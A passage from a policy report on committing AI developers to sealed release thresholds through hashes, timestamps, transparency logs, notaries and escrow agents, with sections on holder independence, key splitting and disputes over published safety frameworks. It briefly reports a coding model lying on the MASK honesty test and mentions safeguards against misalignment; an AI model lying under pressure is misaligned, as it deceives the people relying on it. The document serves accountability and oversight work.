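Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* describes a standard inspection that is not much stronger. Staff open the deposit, count the discs and compare their labels with the supplier's list. The company also sold four levels of testing, which could be adapted to a sealed threshold:

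| Level | For software | For a sealed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inspection | Count the discs and read the labels | Confirm that the right number of files arrived |
| 1. Inventory and analysis | List the files and look for build instructions | Confirm that the record, r and the instructions are there |
| 2. Compile | Rebuild the program from the deposit | Recompute the hash from r and the record |
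| 3. Binary comparison | Compare the result with the program the customer uses | Compare the hash with c in the public log |
| 4. Full usability | Run the rebuilt program and test it | Ask an outsider to apply the record to invented test results |

Skilled staff can take days to test software. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* lists a price of $1,095 for reviewing the files without building the program. Recomputing c takes a computer less than a second and doesn't require the agent's staff to read the threshold. The agent should recompute c when the document arrives and send the result to both the developer and the beneficiary.

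### How many deposits are incomplete

Most published figures come from Iron Mountain, an American storage company that sold these tests. Its *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reported that 66 per cent of deposits were incomplete and that 92 per cent required more input from programmers. The company's undated FAQ puts the first figure at over 76 per cent, repeats the 92 per cent, and adds that 38 per cent of verified deposits contained no build or configuration instructions. In a trade directory, the company cited unnamed studies that put the share of incomplete deposits at 80 to 90 per cent.

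These numbers should be treated with caution. Iron Mountain sells the tests, so it benefits from reporting a high failure rate, and neither its press release nor its FAQ gives the number of deposits behind the percentages. According to Iron Mountain's *The Case for Technology Escrow*, the company tested only about half of its deposits, and the customers who paid for tests may have had more complicated software than the others. NCC Group, which bought the escrow business in 2021 and now runs it as Escode, has the same commercial interest. Even if the true share were half of Iron Mountain's lowest figure, a third of deposits would be incomplete.

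*The Case for Technology Escrow* plausibly explains that suppliers often forget to include build instructions and other companies' tools, which their own programmers take for granted. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a deposit that supports a safety case. The deposit might contain the report but not the test questions, scoring program or exact settings that an outsider would need to repeat the result.

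*With It You Get Escrow* (2005), from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes how the maker of a system used by a company called Trans World went out of business. Because Trans World had paid for thorough verification, it had everything it needed to rebuild the software. ASIS International says escrow and verification together typically cost just under 5 per cent of what the code cost.

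### ICANN's escrow of domain registration data

People register internet domain names through companies called registrars, which keep the record of who holds each name. In early 2007 the registrar RegisterFly collapsed while its owners fought each other in court. ICANN's *Registerfly and Registrars* (2007) estimated that RegisterFly had at least 100,000 customers and about a million names. The company failed to renew names on time, and customers reportedly lost hundreds or possibly thousands of them.

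ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, had a contractual right to inspect and copy RegisterFly's data. RegisterFly refused to let in the two employees ICANN sent to do so. On 5 March, according to ICANN (2007), RegisterFly handed over part of what ICANN had demanded on 21 February.

An escrow deposit would have made the visit unnecessary. ICANN's standard contract of May 2001 required registrars to deposit their data on a schedule that ICANN would set. But ICANN advertised for an agent to receive the deposits only after the RegisterFly crisis, in its *Request for Proposals for Registrar Data Escrow Service* (2007).

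Under ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024), every registrar deposits its full data once a week, and the largest also deposit changes on the other days. The registrar calculates a SHA-256 hash of each file, signs the files and encrypts them so that only the escrow agent can read them. The agent checks the hashes, the signature and every record. It must tell ICANN within 24 hours whether a deposit arrived and whether it passed. If ICANN sends a signed email asking for the data, the agent has to release it within 24 hours, unless the law requires further notice. According to ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Program*, a 2025 version with updates to the data and encryption requirements has replaced these rules.

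A single faulty record is enough for the agent to reject a whole deposit. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Deposit Verification and Error Reporting* (2022) lists the reasons for rejection, which include a date in the future. Once a deposit for a given day has passed verification, the agent may not accept another version for that day. The same rule would prevent an AI developer's staff from replacing a threshold deposited on Monday with a new version that night.

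ICANN has also fixed some weaknesses in the original design. The 2007 draft let registrars choose whether to deposit the real contact details of customers who used a privacy service, and the 2024 rules require them to. The draft would also have made outside agents give ICANN their private decryption keys, so a theft from ICANN could have exposed every agent's deposits. Under the 2024 rules, ICANN and the agents exchange only public keys.

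The programme is a better model for a public commitment than ordinary software escrow, because the beneficiary doesn't need the depositor's consent and the agent may not share owners, managers or staff with the depositor. It works partly because a registrar can't do business without ICANN's accreditation. An AI developer would have to accept such terms voluntarily or be required to by law. The agent can check that an email address has the right form, but not that it belongs to the person named. ICANN-approved agents also delete deposits after a year unless the registrar agrees to a longer period, which is far too soon for a threshold that an investigator may need in 2035.

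### Stale deposits and disputed releases

Suppose the developer deposits a threshold of 200 tasks in March, lowers it to 150 in June and forgets to send the new version. If the agent releases the March record in October, readers will think that a model with a score of 180 was within the limit. Both commercial contracts leave it to the depositor to send updates, and the agent cannot tell when one is missing. ICANN's fixed schedule exposes a missed deposit by the next day. A developer could likewise send a signed statement every month that either includes a new version or confirms that nothing has changed.

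A new version of the document must not replace the old one. SourceFile's deposit form lets the depositor choose whether earlier code is returned or destroyed, which is sensible for software but would erase the record of earlier versions of a commitment.

Disputes can delay a release for a long time. Under Escrow London's template, an official of the supplier can stop a release by certifying that the alleged failure never happened or has been fixed, and the agent has no duty to check this. The supplier has 10 business days to object, either side then has 30 business days to ask for an arbitrator, and both sides have another 10 to submit their documents. If they use all the time allowed, the arbitrator receives the case ten weeks after the customer's first notice. *The Case for Technology Escrow* reports that Iron Mountain also generally waited for joint instructions or an order once the parties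 disagreed.

A secret threshold could stop mattering in less than ten weeks. A fixed release date leaves less to dispute. The contract can also allow the developer only one objection, that it has already opened the record. The agent can check this by recomputing c.

### Insolvency on either side

Escrow agents get more requests when the economy is bad. NCC Group, which sells escrow, said in a report by the legal news service Out-Law that releases in 2009 were 150 per cent above the 2008 level, and blamed the recession. The number of releases can't be worked out from that percentage.

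If a developer goes bankrupt and stops paying its fees, the escrow agent could end up destroying a deposit that was meant to survive the bankruptcy. Under SourceFile's contract, if the fees go unpaid for 30 days after a warning, the agent may end the contract and must then return the deposit to the depositor. If it can't find the depositor within 90 days, it destroys the deposit. The agent could therefore destroy a bankrupt developer's threshold about four months after the first warning. Both contracts let the beneficiary step in and pay, so a regulator should make sure it also receives the warnings. Paying for the full period at the start would be better.

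Bankruptcy law adds to the uncertainty. SourceFile's contract relies on section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which protects companies that hold a licence to a bankrupt company's intellectual property. An outside body waiting to read a safety threshold has no such licence. US courts may also refuse to enforce a clause that applies only because a company has filed for bankruptcy. A release on a fixed date looks safer, though a developer should get legal advice before relying on it.

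The agent can fail as well, and neither contract provides for that. Escrow London can end its agreement for any reason on 60 days' notice, and may delete the deposit if the supplier hasn't collected it within a further 60 days. ICANN gives registrars at least 60 days to choose a new agent if it withdraws its approval of their current one. A developer can protect itself by using two holders in different countries. A German notary's records are safer in this respect, because the law provides for their custody when the notary retires or dies.

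### Theft from the holder

A notary or escrow agent that holds many companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves, and it can also lose deposits by accident. In 2005 Iron Mountain lost a container of backup tapes with personal data on about 600,000 current and former Time Warner employees. Deposited model weights would be worth far more to a thief than a deposited threshold.

Impostors are another risk. Under SourceFile's contract, the agent may act on any email from a person who appears to be authorised, and every employee of the depositor or beneficiary counts as authorised. A thief with access to one junior employee's email account could try to get the deposit. ICANN has a much better rule, which requires a release request to carry ICANN's digital signature. People can also be careless with the paperwork. The beneficiary form attached to The Global Name Registry's contract names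 another company, Marsh USA, as the depositor.

The developer can limit the damage from theft by encrypting the record and giving the key to a different holder, so that a thief would have to steal both the record and the key. The agent can't recompute c from the encrypted record, but the developer can let the agent check the record before encryption. Losing the key would make the deposit useless, but the developer can guard against this by splitting the key into shares, as it can with r. The public log should still hold c, not a hash of the encrypted file.

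### A seal mistaken for approval

When an American notary notarises a safety case, it means that somebody showed an identity document and signed. The notary would have no reason to object if the safety case claimed, based on a test that nobody ran, that the model can't help anyone make a weapon. A company that announces a "notarised safety case" is still likely to impress people who don't know what a notary does.

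The confusion is easier to understand with a civil-law notary, who does more. A German notary must find out what the parties want, explain the legal consequences and refuse to take part in anything plainly unlawful. This legal work doesn't include checking whether the model really scored 18 per cent, so the record proves only that the head of safety told the notary it did.

The developer should therefore describe exactly what the notary did, for example "A California notary verified the identity of the person who signed this document on 1 March 2027". It should be equally exact about an escrow agent's certificate. Escrow London's customers agree that its tests don't guarantee that a deposit is accurate, complete or usable, so a developer that advertises an "independently verified" deposit should specify what the agent tested.

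## Choosing a holder and testing its independence

A developer can use more than one holder. It can send c to both a timestamp authority and a public log at almost no cost, and decide separately whether anyone outside the company should keep the record itself.

### Five questions to answer first

The developer should start with what it has to prove. A timestamp token is enough if only the date matters. If critics are likely to suspect that staff sealed several thresholds and revealed only the convenient one, the developer needs an entry in a log under its own name. If the record has to survive the developer's bankruptcy, someone else needs a copy.

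The choice also depends on who has to believe the proof. A qualified timestamp helps most in an EU court, while journalists can check a log entry themselves. A foreign government may distrust any holder that takes orders from the developer's government.

The choice of holder also depends on how long the proof has to last. A threshold that the company opens after a month can rest on one token, but one that an investigator may need in 2035 could easily outlive the holder. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, has already moved from its older logs to a new design, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

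What a holder may see depends on how secret the record must be. If a leaked threshold would help an attacker, most holders should get only c, and any holder that keeps the record itself should get an encrypted copy.

Finally, staff should try to prove a record's date using only the files they have saved, as if the holder had closed. Customers of WIPO's discontinued timestamp service can still do this, but a customer who left the only copy of a record with an escrow agent could not if the agent closed.

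The biological weapons threshold from the earlier example needs a date and some evidence that it was the only threshold. The public and a Californian investigator both have to trust the date and the evidence, perhaps until 2035, and the number itself may have to stay secret for years. These requirements suggest using two timestamp tokens, a log entry, and an encrypted deposit that no single holder can read.

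| | Timestamp authority | Transparency log | Notary | Escrow agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | c, and usually who asked | c, the developer's name and the subject | In the US, the signer and perhaps only a sheet showing c. In Germany, usually the full text | The record, unless the developer encrypts it |
| What it can fake | The date | The date, or a second list for some readers | The date or the signing | The date of deposit, or the loss of the file |
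| Who can compel it | Courts and agencies in its country, though it has little to hand over | The same, but the entries are already public | Courts, within the limits of professional secrecy | Courts and agencies, perhaps including a bankruptcy court |
| How long its evidence lasts | Until the certificate expires or the algorithm weakens, unless someone renews the token | As long as someone keeps the tree heads and proofs | 100 years for the electronic copy in Germany | While somebody pays |
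| Cost | Free to about 20 Swiss francs a token | Often free | Up to $15 a signature in California; in Germany it depends on the value of the matter | From €100 at INPI to $5,800 for three years with SourceFile |

Price should rarely decide the choice of holder. The escrow agent can do the most damage because it may have the whole record. Publishing c in a log at least stops the agent from swapping in a different record.

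### What to check before calling a holder neutral

Any holder will call itself neutral, so the people relying on it need questions whose answers they can look up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed rules for outside auditors who use confidential information to verify an AI company's safety claims. Many of these rules also suit holders, though a holder's job is much smaller.

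Letting companies choose their own auditors has reportedly caused recurring problems in other industries. A developer will usually choose its own holder, at least until a law requires otherwise, so it is more useful to ask who can dismiss the holder. If the developer can cancel the contract on 60 days' notice and take back the deposit, the holder is only a storage service. The contract should require a named outside body to consent in writing before the holder returns the deposit.

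Financial dependence is easier to measure. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees. Suppose an escrow agent earns $5 million a year and charges the developer $2,000 for the deposit. That is 0.04 per cent of its revenue, too little to be worth lying for. But if the developer also pays the agent $1 million for security testing, the share rises to 20 per cent, and a release the developer dislikes could cost the agent a fifth of its income. The check therefore has to cover everything the developer buys from the holder and its parent company.

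The auditor Arthur Andersen is the standard warning about compromised independence. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other Enron work. When regulators began asking questions in 2001, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents.

Payment can also take less obvious forms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI use is sold, and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. That doesn't make METR's findings wrong, but the company under investigation paid for one of the investigation's main tools.

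Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit, and want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company in either direction. They accept that some rules may have to be relaxed, because so many AI experts own such shares or have recently worked for the companies. The rules need not be relaxed for a holder. Recomputing a hash takes no knowledge of AI, so plenty of suitable people have no connection to the industry.

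Outsiders can find out who controls a release by asking the holder what it would do if the developer told it to do nothing. For a public commitment, a good answer is that it would still publish on the scheduled date, provided that the contract supports this. Waiting for both sides to agree is a bad answer because it lets the developer block the release.

The locations of the holder's servers and of its owners both need checking. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider stores abroad, so they may be able to obtain records from an American company's vault in Frankfurt. In some cases they can also forbid the provider to tell its customer. This is a serious concern for a deposited record but hardly matters for a timestamp authority, which holds only c.

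The holder should also publish a yearly report of how many release requests it received, how many it refused and why, and any security breaches. DigiCert announced the break-in at its log the next day, whereas WoSign at first denied backdating certificates. Even a report of no requests and no breaches is useful, because the holder would contradict it by later admitting to an old breach.

### Relying less on any one holder

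Two timestamp authorities in different countries are better than one, because anyone trying to backdate a record would have to compromise both, whether by bribe, stolen key or court order. If at least one authority is honest, the record existed by the later date. Tokens dated 1 March and 20 April therefore show only that the record existed by 20 April, so a developer should get both on the same day, preferably with different signature algorithms.

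For a log, the developer should look for witnesses that neither the log's operator nor the developer controls. Few are available so far. In April 2026 Google was running witnesses for testing on a best-effort basis and was still preparing one for production use. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* gives an end date of 21 December 2029 for its testing witness, with a new key every year. With an end date, the developer knows how long it has to save the signed tree heads and matching keys.

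### Splitting a key among five holders

The developer can encrypt the record and its blinding value with a key k, give the encrypted file to five holders, and divide k among them so that any three can rebuild it. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the usual method in 1979. The developer picks a prime number p larger than k and two random numbers a and b, and calculates

f(x) = k + ax + bx² (mod p)

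for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Each holder gets one of the five results as its share.

A real key has 256 bits, but small numbers show how it works. If p = 31, k = 20, a = 5 and b = 3, the shares are 28, 11, 0, 26 and 27. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, and k is its value at x = 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can calculate

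k = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 84 − 33 + 0 = 51, which leaves 20 (mod 31).

If only holders 1 and 2 conspire, they can compute 84 − 33 = 51 but still need f(3). It could be any number from 0 to 30, and each would give a different k. All 31 keys are still possible, so the two holders have learned nothing about k from their shares.

A holder could hand in a false share, but there are only ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so the others can try every combination and see which key produces a record that matches c. A dishonest developer is a bigger problem, because it could hand out meaningless shares and leave a record that nobody can open. Verifiable secret sharing, an extension of Shamir's method, lets each holder check that its share fits the others. One holder would still have to recompute c and watch the developer encrypt the file.

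The number of shares needed to recover a key is a compromise between the risk of collusion and the risk of loss. The International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three shares, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his share, and nobody could read the result. According to Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the association decided to repeat the vote and require only two of the three shares.

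Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance over ten years of losing its share, and a separate 5 per cent chance of leaking it, and that the holders fail independently. With five holders, nobody can rebuild the key if three or more lose their shares. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116

or about 1 in 860. A thief also needs three shares, so the chance of a leak is the same, even on the pessimistic assumption that every leaked share reaches the same thief.

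| Arrangement | Chance of loss | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has the key | 5% | 5% |
| Two holders each have the whole key | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three holders, all three shares needed | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Three holders, any two shares needed | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Five holders, any three shares needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Even a 1 per cent chance of an event that hits all five holders, such as a flaw in shared storage software, raises the risk from 0.12 to 1.1 per cent. The holders should therefore use different software. No country should have three or more of them, because its courts could then order disclosure of the whole key.

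### Bodies that could hold AI records

Government institutes that test AI models have staff who are used to handling secrets. Brundage and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But institutes change with their governments. In 2025, the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one dropped "Safety". A record that must last ten years may outlast several governments. Foreign readers may also suspect that the institute would protect its own country's companies.

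Independent evaluators understand the records best. One of them may have run the test that the threshold applies to, and could then announce whether the model passed without revealing the score or the threshold. METR set a precedent when it read an unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the developer's redactions were reasonable. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, also publishes reports independently of the developers.

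Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, and few organisations of that size can promise to exist in 2035. They also depend on developers for access to the next model, which gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing those developers. An evaluator that knows the secret threshold while it scores the model could nudge the score, so the people who hold the record shouldn't be the ones who run the test.

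Auditors will soon be easier to find. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, though the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028 for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

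An auditor is more useful reading the record than keeping it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to internal documents, staff and models, if necessary on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors with that access can open the developer's copy, recompute c, and compare the threshold with the score without taking anything away. This also reduces the risk, raised by Brundage and colleagues, that an auditor with several AI clients might carry secrets from one to another. If the auditor kept the deposit, the developer would have to move it every time it changed auditors.

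Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate information about risk, and Brundage and colleagues think it is worth considering having them pay auditors instead of developers doing so. Insurers are less suitable as holders because, after an accident, an insurer might gain if the record showed that the developer broke its own rules, or if the record disappeared, depending on what the policy covers.

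Universities last longer than almost any company, and their libraries have experience preserving files. This makes them suitable holders for c, tokens and signed tree heads, which contain nothing secret. They are less suitable for holding the record itself, because campus networks are open by design and AI companies fund a lot of university research.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund for assessments, with the first money coming from members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The same fund could easily cover holders' fees, which are tiny compared with the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even a light audit. But if the Forum controlled the fund, its members could still choose the holder indirectly.

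### A regulator as holder

A regulator can demand a record that the developer would rather not produce, doesn't need the developer's fees, and is likely to outlast any single company. Some regulators already receive related documents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that Illinois law requires developers to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Adding c to that filing would take one line. European regulators may get much more access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft EU rules that would let the European Commission examine model weights and the systems that run them. A regulator with that power would learn little more from a deposited threshold.

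The first argument against using a government agency is security. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and stole companies' earnings figures before publication. Traders made more than $4 million from them, and the SEC didn't disclose the intrusion until September 2017. An agency that held every developer's thresholds would be at least as tempting a target. Public records laws may also force it to release documents, unless an exemption applies.

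Governments have their own interests too. They buy AI systems, and some want their own country's companies to succeed, so a minister could press the agency to keep an embarrassing record closed. And if developers expect the regulator to read every threshold on the day they write it, some will write vaguer ones.

Most of these objections apply to the record, not the hash. A regulator should receive c as soon as the developer calculates it. The regulator should also have a legal right to demand the opening, and perhaps hold one of the five key shares. It shouldn't have the only copy of the record or enough shares to read it alone.

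### What developers do at present

No AI developer has publicly reported lodging a release threshold or safety case with an outside holder, although one may have done so privately. Anthropic (2026) publishes hashes of software flaws its model has found, but in a ledger it keeps itself.

The nearest example is WhatsApp, where Meta's AI can summarise users' messages on servers designed so that Meta can't read them. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), before Meta uses a new program, language model or system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) there, it sends a hash of it to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare logs the hash, adds the time and signs it, and the user's phone won't connect without valid signatures. Eligible researchers can examine the programs, but Meta keeps the models and prompts private. The system is meant to protect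 users' messages, not to hold Meta to a promise about releasing models.

Cloudflare passes some of the tests above. It is separate from Meta, and anyone can ask it for the latest entries. But both companies are American, and Cloudflare also does another job for Meta, auditing WhatsApp's log of encryption keys. The log of programs and models is a simple list, not a Merkle tree, so readers can't use consistency proofs and have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it.

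Checking the entries properly was harder than logging them. Trail of Bits' security review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, found that the system did not enforce the separate categories Meta sorts its entries into, and rated this a high-severity flaw. It also found that the check on private files could fail without warning. Meta's current rules set expiry dates for each type of entry and require a phone to reject a proof from the wrong category.

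## Fixing the conditions for a deployment in advance

A developer that wants to seal a release rule can take most of its structure from the safety policies that AI companies already publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluator METR, compares twelve of these policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to add protection. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, and nine give conditions under which they would hold back a release.

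### What a deployment commitment contains

The threshold is the hardest part to write. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because a comparison with the tools available at each release would include last year's AI models, and every release could look like a small step.

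xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely heavily on test scores, while Microsoft describes its thresholds in words because it wants flexibility. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but a test may measure the wrong thing. With a threshold in words, the company has to judge whether the model has crossed it, usually after seeing the results. A developer can use both, by describing the danger in words and naming a score at which it will accept that the model has reached it.

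The commitment also has to fix how hard the testers will try, including the number of attempts at each task and the tools the model can use. Seven of the twelve policies include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities.

Commitments often describe the required safeguards vaguely. Amazon's development teams are to apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold, and almost any measure could fit that description. A checkable commitment would name the safeguard and the result it must achieve, such as a filter that blocks at least 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a named test.

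The record should name the person who can approve a release and a different person who can approve an exception. It also has to list the exceptions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change. A reader who knew only the threshold would misunderstand what OpenAI had promised.

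Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They therefore have to describe the next level of risk before they have a commercial reason to play it down.

### Four disputes over published promises

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how four of the largest developers have fared since. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies, so the companies' explanations below come from a critic's account.

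xAI, the developer of Grok, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline, and Gallagher reports no explanation for the delay. The August version contained an unusually clear rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent.

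xAI explained that the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. If xAI had written an exemption for coding models into the August rule, people could have argued about it then. An exemption that appears a week later, along with a model that needs it, looks like an excuse even if the company had always intended it. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is a rate of lying.)

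OpenAI's dispute was also about wording. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that those safeguards were meant only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

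Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

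The inference is plausible but unproven. Even if Google's account is right, a score that nearly tripled is hard to call immaterial. Google could have prevented the argument by stating in advance how large a score increase, and on which tests, would count as material.

Anthropic changed its safety commitments instead of disputing their meaning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to specific safeguards once a model reached certain abilities, and to pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude some kinds of theft by company insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause.

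Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because finding otherwise would force a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also points out that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, so the law never bound the company to the more detailed policy.

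Timestamps would have settled none of these disputes, because everyone could see when the companies had written their rules. Clearer wording would have helped in the disputes over xAI, OpenAI and Google. A developer could guard against an open change like Anthropic's by promising that any looser version of its rules will apply only to models whose training starts after that version is published. It could later drop that promise too, but it would have to do so publicly, and a model already in testing would clearly have come under the old rule.

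### The White House commitments

The most systematic check on such promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and answered them for all 16 companies using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

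| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it reports can't average more than 17.)

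These figures measure published evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored zero. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them met the commitment by default because they don't make models that produce either.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and disagreed on 117 of them, nearly a quarter. Wang and colleagues trace many of these disagreements to ambiguous wording, and recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. If the White House had tested its draft on two readers, it would have found the ambiguity before any company signed.

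### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must comply with the framework it publishes and review it at least once a year. It must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Violating its own framework can cost the developer up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's Attorney General can sue.

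New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day rule for explaining changes but requires somewhat more detail in the framework. Its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

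New York's rules on redaction match California's, including the requirement that developers keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither law requires them to deposit a hash of it with anyone, or specifies when the five years begin. If the period runs from publication, a developer that redacted a threshold in January 2026 could lawfully destroy its record of the threshold in January 2031, even if people were still using the model.

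A developer can also avoid the retention duty. SB 53 requires it to describe its approach to defining thresholds, which it may be able to do without giving a number. If the framework never contained a number, the developer has no number to redact and no unredacted copy to keep.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify what they claim. If a company redacts a threshold, though, those bodies can check its claim only against a file the company holds.

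Illinois requires longer retention but still leaves the records with developers. They must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years after that, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law gives no state body an explicit right to see the reports. In New York, the office that enforces the RAISE Act may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. California may also tighten its rules. Its governor ordered state agencies in September to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026).

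### A release rule from day 0 to day 90

Suppose the developer from the earlier example seals its rule for model A on 1 March 2027 (day 0). The developer will not release the model if it completes more than 200 of 1,000 biological weapons tasks. The developer will open the record on day 90, by which time it expects to have stronger safeguards in place. The model completes 180 tasks.

| Day | What the developer does | What the public can check | What an auditor with access can check |
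|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 March) | Seals the rule as c1, gets two timestamp tokens and enters c1 in a public log | A rule for this model and hazard exists, and the log has no other | c1 matches a rule that is clear enough to apply |
| 10 to 20 (11 to 21 March) | Runs the tests, then seals the results as c2 and logs them | c1 came before c2 | The testers followed the rule |
| 30 (31 March) | Releases the model and publishes a summary of the tests | Whatever the summary reveals, but not whether the score was within the limit | The score in c2 is below the limit in c1 |
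| 90 (30 May) | Opens both records | The limit was 200, the score was 180, and both match their hashes | Nothing further |

The timestamp authorities and the log's operator can check none of this, since they never see the rule or the score.

Sealing the results on day 20 stops staff from adjusting the score after they decide to release, but it doesn't show that day 10 was the first time anyone tested the model. The developer can narrow this gap by using a random number that a public source publishes on day 10 to choose the 1,000 tasks from a larger pool, so nobody could have run exactly that test earlier.

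A secret trial on other tasks from the pool would still have told staff a lot. If the model can complete about 18 per cent of the pool, the typical gap between its scores on two random sets of 1,000 tasks is

√(2 × 0.18 × 0.82 / 1,000) = 0.017

or about 17 tasks. Nineteen times out of twenty, the scores will be within 34 tasks of each other. Staff who saw a score of 180 in February could set a limit of 220 in March and be almost certain to pass.

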